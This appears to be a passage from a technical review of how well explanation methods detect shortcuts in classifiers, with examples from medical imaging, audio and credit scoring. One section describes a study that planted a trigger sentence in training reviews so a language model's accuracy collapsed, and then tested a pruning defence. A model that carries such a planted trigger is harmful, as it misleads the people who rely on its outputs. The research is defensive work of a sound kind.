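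One remedy is to vary the strength of the planted shortcut. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers add a coloured patch to a share of the dog pictures in a training set, at 17 levels from 0% to 100%. They train a separate network on each version, then add the patch to pictures of ships to measure how much each network relies on it. With a design like this, testers can look for the level of reliance at which an explanation method begins to detect the shortcut.

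Casper and colleagues also used SNAFUE on ordinary networks with no planted triggers. They found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make a network label the image "carton", and that adding young children to a tandem bicycle could make it label the image "tricycle". They attribute both errors to biases in the training data. The method also reproduced all nine earlier examples they knew of in which researchers had fooled an ImageNet network by pasting one natural picture into another. These cases show that synthesis can uncover natural faults, though nobody knows how many it missed.

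### Shortcuts in recorded sound

A test with naturally occurring features is less artificial than one with tags or patches. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, used real recordings in which two sounds occur together. In one dataset, every training clip of applause also contained laughter. They built five such pairs and trained one classifier on each, plus five comparison classifiers on clips without the second sound.

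To find out which shortcuts the classifiers had learned, they first tested all five on clips without the second sound. Four did significantly worse. The largest drop was for the sound of liquids, where average recall fell from 0.85 to 0.58 without the female speech. The classifier trained on dogs with a ticking clock showed no significant change, so it had apparently not learned to use the clock.

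The explanation method starts with individual clips, as SpRAy does. It masks short stretches of sound to find which ones affect the output, and keeps only the most important 10% of each clip. Six audio-language models describe these fragments. A text model then condenses the descriptions of 30 clips into a few concepts for the class, and the method keeps a concept if at least three audio models support it.

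The results included "laughter" for applause, "male speech" for cars and "speaking" for liquids, so the method exposed three of the four learned shortcuts. For birds recorded in wind, it returned only "continuous sound", which a person listening to the clips might or might not recognise as wind. For dogs, it returned nothing about clocks. This test provides better evidence than a planted patch that a method can detect unsuspected shortcuts, because the sounds are natural and the method isn't given a list of candidate shortcuts.

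The evidence about false alarms is weaker. None of the shortcut concepts appeared for the comparison classifiers, but those classifiers' clips did not contain the second sound, so there was no laughter for the method to detect. A proper test would use clips that contain laughter and a classifier that does not rely on it. Only one case, the dogs and the clock, comes close to this.

The method also reported "crowd noise" for applause in a comparison classifier. Of the 30 clips it examined, 21 had labels related to crowds. Bolaños and colleagues count this as a possible unexpected shortcut, but crowds are usually present when people applaud, and whether the classifier should use crowd noise depends on its purpose. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) makes the same point about SpRAy's outlier clusters.

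Language models have thus made it easier to name a fault, but only once the examples contain it.

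## Methods that look beyond the available examples

If none of the available pictures shows a fault, a user has to create new inputs or examine the network another way. Researchers have tried generating images from the network, adding or removing a concept in existing images, weakening the parts of the network that no example uses, proving statements about all inputs, and working out how the network computes its outputs.

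The zebra network with the hidden unit is a useful test case for all of these methods. Its logit is $a_1-3\max(0,\,a_1+a_2-8)$, where $a_1$ is stripe strength and $a_2$ is brightness. The second term makes the network reject zebras in bright snow, but no available example activates it.

### Images generated from the network

Wu and colleagues generate "class impressions", which are images intended to show what a network has learned about a class. They start from the single disturbance $\delta$ that changes the network's prediction for a whole class of images, and record how far it lowers the activation of each unit. For unit $j$ with activation $f_j$, and images $x_1,\dots,x_N$ of the class, the importance is

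$$s_j=\max\Big(0,\;\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\big(f_j(x_i)-f_j(x_i-\delta)\big)\Big).$$

One method combines a layer's feature maps into a single detector for a class, weighting each map by the total importance of its units. It then adjusts an image until the image activates this detector as strongly as possible. The only outside knowledge it uses about what photographs look like is a penalty that keeps the image smooth, so the image's content comes from the network.

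The impressions for "tarantula" reproduce the spider's texture. TCAV can't suggest a concept like this, and SpRAy can only highlight parts of existing images. Impressions from ResNet-50 are closer in colour to real photographs than those from GoogleNet or VGG-16.

The evidence for the impressions is thin. Wu and colleagues show them only as pictures, and they chose the layer by eye, taking the first one in which the class became recognisable, which favours impressions that look right. They did test the importance values quantitatively. Small networks given only the detectors' output recognised the classes with 95–98% accuracy, compared with 84–89% when the weights came from averaged gradients, as in TCAV. Adding the five most important concepts to a blank image recovered over 74% of the original accuracy. These are good results, but they come from ImageNet pictures.

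The disturbance also comes from existing images, so those images determine which features an impression can contain, even though the impression itself is a new image. In the zebra network, the hidden unit's activation is already 0 on every example, so the disturbance can't lower it. The unit's importance is therefore 0, and the detector leaves it out.

A user could avoid this by maximising the class logit directly, as some of the synthesis methods tested on planted triggers do. But an inactive unit has a slope of zero, so the search gets no information about it until it happens to reach an image that activates it. The unit in this example also lowers the zebra logit, so a search for a high zebra logit would move away from images that activate it.

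### Adding and removing a concept

TCAV moves an activation in a direction that it learned from pictures. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (Goyal, Feder and colleagues, 2019) proposes changing the picture instead. Suppose cars and bicycles often appear together in the training photographs, but the network recognises bicycles without relying on cars. Editing out the cars would hardly change the output for "bicycle", but TCAV may still give "car" a high score for "bicycle" because the two concepts are correlated in the data. Goyal and colleagues call this problem confounding.

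The Causal Concept Effect of a concept $C$ on a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I)\mid do(C=1)\big]-\mathbb{E}_g\big[f(I)\mid do(C=0)\big].$$

Here $f(I)$ is the classifier's output for image $I$, and $g$ is the process that produces the images. The notation $do(C=1)$ means putting the concept into the image and leaving everything else unchanged. This differs from selecting images that already contain cars, because those images would also contain more bicycles. If the average probability of "bicycle" is 0.90 with cars inserted and 0.88 with cars removed, the effect of cars is 0.02.

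Goyal and colleagues demonstrated the problem with images of a single bar, which a network had to classify as horizontal or vertical. They made 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical bars red. The network learned to ignore colour, so the true effect of colour was zero, but colour's TCAV score was 1.0.

They think the correlation made TCAV's result misleading, and a small calculation shows how this can happen. Let $a_1$ be 1 for a horizontal bar and 0 for a vertical one, let $a_2$ be 1 for red and 0 for green, and let the logit for "horizontal" be $a_1$. If both classes are equally common, 90% of the red bars are horizontal but only 10% of the green ones are. The average activations of red and green bars thus differ by $(0.8,\,1)$. A step in this direction raises $a_1$ as well as $a_2$, so it raises the logit for every image and the score is 1.0.

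Choosing red and green bars with the same mix of orientations would correct the direction to $(0,1)$ and make the slope zero, but the user would have to know to balance orientation.

Removing a car from a photograph without changing anything else is much harder than recolouring a bar. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a type of image generator, on the classifier's own training data. The autoencoder produces an image from a class label, a concept label and a list of numbers that determine the rest of the image. In one version, it generates two images from the same list, one with the concept and one without. In the other, it infers the list from a real image and generates a counterpart with the concept added or removed.

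They could check both versions on the bars and on pictures of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object, because they controlled how these images were made:

| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Two generated images | Real image and counterpart | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar colour | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.76 |
| Bar colour | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
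| Bar colour | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.94 |
| Pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The estimates from two generated images are close to the truth, but those that start from real images are sometimes far too low. An auditor who saw the effect of 0.04 in the second row might have approved a network that relied heavily on colour.

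Scores in the TCAV column can't be compared directly with the true effects, because a neutral TCAV score is 0.5 and a neutral effect is 0. The scores tend to rise with the true effect, but they are nearly the same for effects of 0.33 and 0.69, and the score of 0.76 for a network that ignores colour is a false positive.

Goyal and colleagues also tested a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into men and women. They did not know the true effect of blond hair on the classifier's output, so they compared their estimates with those from StarGAN, another image generator. With the most biased training data, the StarGAN estimate was 0.52, and the two versions of their method gave 0.59 and 0.51. The agreement is encouraging, but different generators can produce the same error, for example by changing the make-up along with the hair.

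A generator trained on biased pictures may also mix up the concepts, adding cars when it should add bicycles. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that changing the class label has a large effect and that changing a random label has almost none. On coloured digits, the average effect was 0.152 for the class label, where they expected at most about 0.2, and 0.003 for the random label. They warn that a generator can pass both checks and still give a wrong estimate. The definition also assumes that someone can change one concept while the others stay the same, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other.

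CaCE could expose the hidden unit in the zebra network, because adding bright snow to a picture of a zebra would lower the logit. However, someone has to think of testing snow, and the generator has to make it bright enough. If the fault affects only a few zebras, the average effect may also be too small to reveal it.

### Counterexamples without a named concept

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* describes a method that doesn't need a named concept. An image generator changes a picture until the classifier gives it another label. A teacher, either a person or a program, then judges whether the feature that defines the class has changed.

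Suppose the classifier labels people as blond or not blond, and the generator starts from a picture of a blond woman. If the altered picture shows a blond man and the classifier labels him "not blond", it is probably using gender as a shortcut. The method adds this picture to the training data with the correct label, "blond", retrains the classifier and repeats the process. Comparing the two pictures can also reveal that the classifier relies on size or on the absence of something, which heatmaps show poorly.

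The researchers compared the retrained classifiers on five datasets. They split each dataset into four groups, namely each of the two classes with and without the misleading feature, and averaged the accuracy over the groups:

| Task | Misleading feature | Original classifier | Best other method | Generated counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
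| Smiling | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Stage of ovarian follicles | Size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

The other methods had an advantage because they received perfect labels for the misleading feature. The generated counterexamples also helped when the misleading feature matched the class label perfectly in the training data, which the researchers tested with the squares and the copyright tags. In that case, no available picture contradicts the shortcut, and the two main competing methods can't work.

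In most of the experiments, though, the teacher was a second network trained on data without the misleading correlation. A hospital with such data could train its classifier on it directly. The researchers tested a human teacher only on the squares, where the judgement is easy, and the human's answers improved the classifier. A teacher that answered at random reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

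The choice of generator also mattered. One alternative brought no improvement on the squares or the tissue images, and another lowered the accuracy on tissue images from 55.3% to 48.4%. These results measure how well the counterexamples repair a classifier, not whether a person who sees them can predict what the classifier will do next.

### Weakening what no example used

Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, try to protect a user from a shortcut that nobody has found. The user receives a network from another organisation, without its training data. A small sample of pictures contains no trace of the shortcut, and the network's predictions and attribution maps for these pictures look right. Linhardt and colleagues' method, explanation-guided exposure minimisation, keeps the parts of the network that it uses to process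 the sample and weakens the rest.

In a simplified form, the method looks at each connection separately. Let $a$ be the activation of the unit where the connection starts, and $w_{\mathrm{old}}$ the original weight. The new weight $w$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[a^2]\,(w-w_{\mathrm{old}})^2+\lambda w^2 ,$$

where the average is over the user's sample. The first term keeps the explanations of the sample close to the original ones, and the second penalises any sensitivity to the unit. The solution is

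$$w=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a^2]+\lambda}\;w_{\mathrm{old}} .$$

With $\lambda=1$, a unit whose squared activation averages 9 keeps 90% of its influence, and one with an average of 0.1 keeps 9%. A unit that is inactive on the whole sample loses all its influence. This would remove the hidden unit from the zebra network without anyone having to know it exists.

A single unit often contributes to both a valid feature and a shortcut, so removing units one by one may not be enough. Linhardt and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which finds the main directions in which the sample's activations vary and weakens the others. They tested it on digits, skin lesions and ImageNet photographs, using networks that had learned a shortcut from their training data. The user's sample had up to 700 different pictures per class, none containing the shortcut. The researchers then added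 the shortcut to every test picture.

On the digits, the feature was a small mark in the corner of many of the 8s. It reduced the original network's accuracy by about 30%, while the second version of the method kept accuracy within 4% of its original level. No method entirely removed the shortcut on the skin lesions, which were harder, and only the second version improved accuracy on pictures with the misleading coloured patches by more than ten percentage points. Ordinary retraining on the clean sample left accuracy on those pictures almost unchanged, so a hospital can't assume that retraining on a few hundred clean pictures will remove a shortcut from a network.

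On ImageNet, the method reduced reliance on the watermark in pictures of cartons, although ordinary retraining did better in one of the three comparisons. It didn't help with the grey frame around mountain bikes. Linhardt and colleagues suspect that the frame had too little effect for suppressing it to make up for the useful features that the method also weakened.

The loss of accuracy is clearest in an experiment with film reviews. The researchers added a sentence containing the words "unrefined opinion" to 25% of the positive reviews in the training data. The resulting language model classified 92.4% of ordinary reviews correctly, but only 50% when every review ended with that sentence, no better than guessing. After the weakening, the accuracy was 90.1% on ordinary reviews and 88.8% on reviews with the sentence. The model split "unrefined" into pieces, one of which was "fine", and the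 shortcut didn't develop when the researchers left out "unrefined".

A user can measure the loss of ordinary accuracy but not the gain in robustness, because the sample contains no examples of the shortcut. Linhardt and colleagues suggest choosing the strongest setting that lowers accuracy on the clean sample by no more than 1–5%. The best setting varied between datasets. Smaller samples generally led to a larger loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures, because they didn't cover all the features the network needed.

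This is also the main danger in medicine. If the sample contains no patients with a rare condition, the method treats the signs of that condition like a watermark. A similar problem appeared in a test with photographs of faces. The weakened network recognised blond hair more often in men and people wearing neckties, whom the original network had often missed. But it did worse on people wearing hats and on blurred pictures, where the hair is hard to see and the original network had relied on weaker clues.

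The method adds protection when a SpRAy analysis has found nothing suspicious, but it doesn't show what it removed. Linhardt and colleagues suggest monitoring cases where the original and weakened networks disagree after deployment. A user could inspect them to find the features that the sample lacked.

### Proofs about every input

Proving a global necessary reason, the strict kind of claim described earlier, would cover inputs that no sample contains. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study how hard such proofs are. For a classifier $\mathcal{M}$ with $n$ yes-or-no features, a condition $\phi$ is a global necessary reason for class $c$ if

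$$\text{for all } x\in\{0,1\}^n:\quad \mathcal{M}(x)=c\;\Rightarrow\; x \text{ satisfies } \phi .$$

A condition can require a feature to have a certain value, or two features to be equal or different, and it can combine several such requirements. An empty condition is always a necessary reason but is uninformative, so Calautti and colleagues look for minimal necessary reasons, which are satisfied by as few inputs as possible.

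Suppose the zebra network's only features are whether a picture is striped and whether it is bright. The original network labels every striped picture "zebra", so its minimal necessary reason is "striped". The network with the hidden unit rejects bright pictures, so its minimal necessary reason is "striped and not bright". The added condition reveals the fault without any photograph of a zebra in bright snow.

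Such conditions are easy to check for a perceptron, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If a perceptron has three features with weights 5, 1 and 1 and a threshold of 4, the highest possible total without the first feature is 2, so that feature is necessary to reach the threshold. This check doesn't work for a network with several layers, because the effect of one feature depends on the others.

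Calautti and colleagues prove that checking a proposed reason for a multilayer network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to verify, but no known algorithm can always find one, or rule out all of them, in a reasonable time. The number of possible inputs grows from about a million with 20 yes-or-no features to about $10^{30}$ with 100. Checking that a reason is also minimal is probably harder still (D<sup>P</sup>-complete), because it requires both that the reason has no counterexample and that every stricter condition has one. These are worst-case results, and Calautti and colleagues point out that SAT solvers, programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, are often efficient on such problems.

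Image classifiers raise a problem that faster computers won't solve. Their inputs are pixels, so a proof about their features would concern pixel values rather than stripes. Even if someone defined stripes precisely, "striped" would probably not be a necessary reason for "zebra", because people can make a network label a noise image as a zebra, as Kim and colleagues did. One such image is enough to refute the claim that stripes are necessary, even if it is unlikely to appear in use.

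The approach is better suited to networks with a few meaningful features. It could apply to the last step of a concept bottleneck model, where the model derives a diagnosis from medical signs, provided that each sign is either present or absent. The proof would cover the step from signs to diagnosis, but not whether the model detects the signs correctly.

### Estimates over a distribution

Koriche and Bounia require inputs that agree on a set $K$ of features to receive the same label usually, rather than always. They measure the probability that a classifier gives the same label to two random inputs that agree on $K$. If 90% of the inputs in a group that agrees on $K$ receive one label and 10% receive the other, two random members of the group receive the same label with probability $0.9^2+0.1^2=0.82$. The overall value is the average over all groups, weighted by size.

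Finding the best set of at most $k$ features is difficult. A greedy search adds whichever feature helps most at each step, so it can miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. Either feature alone is useless, so the greedy search stops, although the two together determine every output.

Koriche and Bounia write the classifier as a sum of simple terms, each involving only some of the features. They estimate the large terms by querying the classifier on generated inputs, discard features with little influence, and compare all the remaining feature sets. In a test with artificial classifiers where the important features worked only in combination, their algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. The greedy search missed it in 28 of the 30 runs that allowed three or more features.

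They also tested both algorithms on small neural networks trained on nine datasets with 8–20 features. Their algorithm found the best possible set in 246 of 270 runs, compared with 211 for the greedy search. The greedy search's sets were only slightly worse on these datasets, so the practical advantage was small.

The theory guarantees that, with high probability, the disagreement rate for the chosen set lies within a margin $\epsilon$ of the best possible rate. In most of the experiments, $\epsilon$ was 0.35. This guarantee is weak, since the disagreement rate can't exceed 0.5, but the actual results were much better than guaranteed. Halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the number of samples by about 16, and allowing one more yes-or-no feature multiplies it by four. With sets of five features, a run took between 4 and 41 minutes on the datasets for which Koriche and Bounia report times. With about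 60 features, a run took several hours and the guarantee no longer had any practical value.

The assumption that features vary independently is a more serious problem. For the network trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants, the three features that best explained its behaviour were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences and whether they are under 25. The algorithm generates these answers independently, so some of its artificial people are both over 31 and under 25. If half the people in the data are over 31 and a fifth are under 25, a tenth of the artificial people are impossible. The explanation therefore partly describes how the network treats people who can't exist.

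A rare fault can also disappear in the average. Suppose half of all pictures are striped and 1% are bright, and the zebra network rejects every bright picture. Stripes alone then give a probability of agreement of about 0.99, so brightness seems to add almost nothing. This is a fair summary of ordinary use, but it hides a fault that matters to someone who photographs zebras in snow, where many pictures are bright.

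### Explaining the mechanism

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that collecting separate explanations will never be enough to make complex systems safe. They reason that safety requires people to anticipate what a system will do in new situations, and that there are too many possible inputs to test them all. People therefore also need to know how the parts of the trained system work together to produce its behaviour. They call this kind of explanation holistic.

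A global explanation doesn't have to be holistic in this sense. For example, a plot of the average effect of income on a model's output concerns the whole model, but it doesn't show how the model calculates that output. Kästner and Crook say that no existing global method comes close to a holistic explanation.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, the image-text model that TextCAVs relies on. When researchers stuck a paper label with a word such as "phone" on an object such as an apple, CLIP classified the object as the thing named on the label. They say ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. A heatmap that highlights the label would show that it matters, but not why it outweighs the apple in CLIP's classification. Researchers who studied the model's internal structure found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake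 easy to understand and predict.

The example supports the claim that knowing the mechanism helps people anticipate failures. SpRAy would probably have missed this failure, since few ordinary photographs show an apple with a misleading label. TCAV could have tested written words as a concept, but only if somebody had already suspected them. The evidence from the neurons only suggests that labels could mislead CLIP. Someone has to photograph labelled objects and test CLIP on them to find out how often this happens and how large a label has to be.

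### The curve detectors

To show that such explanations are possible, Kästner and Crook describe how Chris Olah and his colleagues studied InceptionV1 (also called GoogleNet). Olah's team generated images that strongly activate individual neurons, and used these images to sort the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families, such as detectors for lines, colour contrasts and curves. They then followed the connections backwards from the curve detectors to the input. Simple edge detectors feed into detectors for lines and rough curves, which feed into the curve detectors. This group of connected neurons, called a circuit, spans five early layers and contains about 50,000 parameters.

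To check this account, the team first confirmed that the neurons respond to curves in natural photographs. The neurons might still have been detecting particular curved objects, so the team also tested them on artificial curves with different colours and fillings. Finally, one of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same design, and its responses were very similar to the original circuit's. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, because a wrong account would probably have failed it.

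TCAV could show that a layer represents curves and that a class logit rises with them. The circuit also shows how the network calculates the curves. More importantly, the weights are the same for every input. Even without a picture of a zebra in snow, someone could read the weights of the hidden unit in the zebra network and see that it responds to strong stripes combined with brightness, and that its output lowers the zebra logit.

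### Partial accounts and their cost

But the curve circuit is a very small part of the network. The circuit's 50,000 parameters are around 1% of GoogleNet's several million, and it ends long before the network distinguishes one class from another. Kästner and Crook present it as proof that detailed explanation is possible, not as an explanation of the whole classifier. Partial knowledge can be enough to find a fault, as it was with CLIP. Ruling out faults is much harder, because an account that covers 99% of the zebra network could leave out the one unit that fails in bright snow.

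Researchers also test the parts on finite sets of pictures, so the usual limits of sampling apply. The evidence for the curve circuit is still better than a random sample of the same size would provide, because the team chose the artificial curves to separate two competing explanations. Kästner and Crook warn that researchers who rely too much on generated images may see what they expect, and recommend combining several kinds of evidence.

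Kästner and Crook accept that this work can take far more time and labour than applying an existing explanation method. Tracing a circuit requires specialists to form hypotheses and design experiments to test them. If a hospital retrains its network, the specialists may have to repeat much of the work, since retraining can change the network's internal structure. Kästner and Crook mention attempts to automate parts of the process, methods that look for features spread across many neurons, and methods that test a proposed mechanism by systematically changing parts of the network.

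## What these explanations can support in high-stakes decisions

When a hospital is considering a supplier's classifier, TCAV and SpRAy help most with deciding whether to reject it or ask for a repair, because people can test a suspected fault directly. They help less with deciding whether to approve the classifier for use on patients, noticing if it later stops working well, and telling patients who ask why they received a particular result.

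### Rejecting or repairing a model

A SpRAy cluster or an unexpected TCAV score gives the hospital a reason to suspect a shortcut. To confirm it, someone has to change the suspected feature in some pictures and check whether the output changes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the source tag on horse pictures. If it does, the edited pictures show the fault whether or not the explanation was reliable.

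Repairing a network is risky without first testing whether the suspected problem causes its errors. In the diabetic retinopathy study, for example, nobody had checked whether the network's emphasis on one type of aneurysm caused its errors, so reducing that emphasis could have made the network worse.

The hospital also needs to know how much harm the shortcut does. Suppose a tag appears on 4% of its X-rays, and removing the tag changes the diagnosis for half of them. The tag then changes the diagnosis for about 2% of patients. That is probably unacceptable in cancer screening but may be tolerable in a tool that sorts an archive.

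Repairing a network changes it, so the earlier results no longer apply. The hospital has to repeat the editing test and measure accuracy on ordinary pictures, since a repair can also remove useful features.

### Brain scans and the outline of the brain

Deciding whether a feature is a shortcut can be harder than finding the feature. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in magnetic resonance scans of the head. They took 990 scans of 159 patients and 990 scans of 201 healthy people, matched by age and sex, from ADNI, a widely used research database. They kept all scans of a person in the same part of the data, so the networks were tested on people whose scans were not used in training. The test set was 15% of the data, or only about 54 people.

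Before training such a network, researchers often use software to remove the skull and everything else outside the brain from the scans, a step called skull-stripping. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that this step creates a feature that networks exploit. They prepared the scans in eight ways: with or without skull-stripping, and either in greyscale or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. The black-and-white versions keep shapes but remove the contrast between grey and white matter. At the lowest threshold, a skull-stripped scan shows mostly the outline of the brain.

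The researchers trained a small network up to 30 times on each version. They also ran the trained networks on scans from two Austrian studies, one of healthy people and one of patients. These are the average accuracies:

| Version of the scans | ADNI | Austrian scans |
|---|---|---|
| Whole head, shades of grey | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Whole head, lowest threshold | about 62.5% | 52.5% |
| Whole head, middle threshold | 72.7% | 51.9% |
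| Whole head, highest threshold | 78.0% | 69.5% |
| Skull-stripped, shades of grey | 81.6% | 72.9% |
| Skull-stripped, lowest threshold | 78.1% | 58.5% |
| Skull-stripped, middle threshold | 79.6% | 52.2% |
| Skull-stripped, highest threshold | 81.6% | about 68% |

On the skull-stripped ADNI scans, removing the shades of grey lowered accuracy by at most 3.5 percentage points, so they can be classified almost as well from shape alone. Accuracy was stable only across the skull-stripped versions and one of the others, although the abstract describes it as stable across the preprocessing conditions.

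In the LRP maps of the skull-stripped scans, relevance was concentrated at the edge of the tissue. The maps for the ordinary skull-stripped scans had an average correlation of 0.58 with those for the lowest-threshold version, compared with 0.13 for whole heads in shades of grey. The network given the shades of grey therefore seems to have used many of the same places as the one given little more than an outline.

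The conclusion about skull-stripping rests mainly on the comparison of the eight versions, with SpRAy playing a minor part. Tinauer and colleagues clustered both the scans and the maps, and the groups of maps matched the diagnosis for only one version, whole heads at the highest threshold. The maps in one of those groups highlighted parts of the skull, which the researchers call an unexpected way to recognise Alzheimer's. This is a useful lead, but nobody edited the skulls in the scans to test it.

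That comparison shows what a network can learn from an outline, but it doesn't prove that the network trained on ordinary skull-stripped scans relies on the outline, because a separate network produced the black-and-white result. A more direct test would be to move the edge of the brain mask slightly on a test scan, leave the tissue inside unchanged, and rerun the network trained on ordinary scans.

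Even then, the outline might be a legitimate feature. Alzheimer's shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume in diagnosis. The outline becomes a problem if it also reflects the software or the scanner, and the Austrian scans suggest that it does. Although the preprocessing was identical, skull-stripped brains in the two collections differed systematically in volume. Skull-stripping improved accuracy by 10.5 points on ADNI but by only 0.6 points on the Austrian scans.

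Tinauer and colleagues are rightly cautious about the cause of this drop. Networks trained on whole heads at the middle threshold lost 21 points without any skull-stripping, so reducing the scans to black and white can also make a network fragile. The Austrian patients and healthy people came from separate studies, which may have differed in other ways. The researchers had also tuned the network design for ordinary skull-stripped scans, which may have favoured that version on ADNI.

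A hospital could still act on these results. The network's accuracy on local scans is a good reason not to use it as it is, and the suspected shortcut is a reason to start any repair with the preprocessing. Tinauer and colleagues recommend testing how sensitive a network is to preprocessing choices before any clinical use.

### Approving a model for use

A SpRAy analysis that finds nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence than a confirmed shortcut. Suppose 200 of 1,000 networks rely on a serious shortcut, and an analysis flags half of these networks and a fifth of the clean ones:

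| Result of the analysis | Networks with a shortcut | Clean networks |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 160 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 640 |

Only 38% of the flagged networks rely on a shortcut, but the hospital can find out which ones by editing the suspected feature in pictures. About 14% of the networks that pass also rely on a shortcut, compared with 20% of all the networks before the analysis. The hospital can't run the same test on the networks that pass, because nobody knows which feature to edit.

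These rates are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for natural shortcuts. Even an analysis that found every shortcut in its sample would miss any that don't appear there.

Before approving a classifier, a hospital needs to know how accurate it is on recent local images, broken down by scanner and patient group, and how it performs on unusual cases. Explanations can help the hospital choose those cases. For example, if a SpRAy cluster shows relevance on the skull, the hospital can include scans in which the skull looks unusual. The results of these tests should count for more than agreement between the TCAV scores and medical textbooks.

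### Monitoring a model in use

Explanations are useful for monitoring because the hospital can compute them before it knows the correct diagnoses. For example, it could run SpRAy every month on the images that the network classified as melanoma. A new cluster might reveal that a clinic has started to draw ink marks around suspicious moles. Staff would then have to check whether the ink affects the network's output.

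If the explanations stay the same, the hospital learns much less. In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues tested how much TCAV scores change between collections of skin images. They trained 16 network designs on each of three collections (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK), producing 48 networks that distinguish melanomas from harmless moles. The concepts were eight signs from a checklist that dermatologists use, such as regular and irregular streaks. For each sign and network, the researchers trained 20 CAVs on a separate collection labeled with these signs.

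They then computed TCAV scores with each of the three collections as the class set. When combining the scores, they used 1 minus the score for any sign that suggests the opposite class, so a high value always means the network responds as a dermatologist would expect. Switching the class set changed the median combined score by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. The largest change for a single network was 0.238.

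Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that users can apply TCAV to new collections without extra effort. However, their results also suggest that TCAV scores could stay almost the same while a network's diagnoses get worse, which would be a problem for monitoring. They didn't measure accuracy themselves, but they cite earlier work in which it often fell considerably when networks moved to a different collection.

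A simple example shows how this can happen. Let $s$ be the strength of irregular streaks in a picture, and let the melanoma logit be

$$h(s)=s-3,$$

with "melanoma" as the answer whenever $h$ is positive. If melanomas have $s=5$ and harmless moles have $s=1$, the network is always right. A new camera with half the contrast lowers these values to 2.5 and 0.5, so the network now misses every melanoma. But the slope is 1 for every picture from either camera, so the TCAV score is always 1.0.

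The study's design probably also contributed to the stable scores. Each network's CAVs stayed fixed while the class set changed, so the scores could change only through the gradients. The researchers took the activations just after the last convolutional layer, close to the output, where gradients may vary little between pictures. If only an affine layer followed, each CAV's score would not depend on the class set. Some scores did change, so this can't explain the whole result.

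The CAVs were also fairly weak. Their average F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.705, compared with about 0.5 for classifiers trained on random labels. Nicolson and colleagues had judged melanoma CAVs with accuracies of 60–75% too poor to produce meaningful TCAV scores.

A hospital that monitors a classifier therefore has to keep checking a sample of its diagnoses against confirmed results. The sample has to be large, since even with 1,000 independent cases the margin of error on the accuracy estimate is about four percentage points.

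### Justifying one person's outcome

A TCAV score can't justify a decision about one person. If the score for "high debt" is 0.9 in the class "loan refused", an applicant who complains may be among the 10% whose conceptual sensitivity $S$ isn't positive. That applicant's own $S$ is more relevant, but it doesn't show how much the debt contributed to the refusal.

SpRAy can identify which earlier cases have attribution maps similar to a patient's map. If the patient's map falls into a cluster of maps that highlight a hospital tag, a doctor should review the diagnosis. The patient still needs an explanation based on their own scan.

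An explanation of a high-stakes decision may have to meet legal requirements, as in American credit law. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the notices that lenders must send when they refuse credit. Lenders must state the "principal reasons", and the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The regulator withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025 and changed other parts of the rules in 2026, but the duty to give accurate reasons remains.

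Researchers disagree about how to measure whether an explanation is accurate. One measure checks whether the model's output stays the same when only the features in the explanation are kept. Another checks whether the output changes when those features are removed. If an applicant has two problems and either one alone would lead to refusal, an explanation that includes only one of them scores well on the first measure and badly on the second. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders.

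The choice of method can also change which reasons the applicant receives. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in score among the applicant's factors. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Missed payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 points to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and recent inquiries.

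Yet correcting the figure for credit use alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If that figure was an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. Listing the factors with the largest individual effects wouldn't always work. When either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter.

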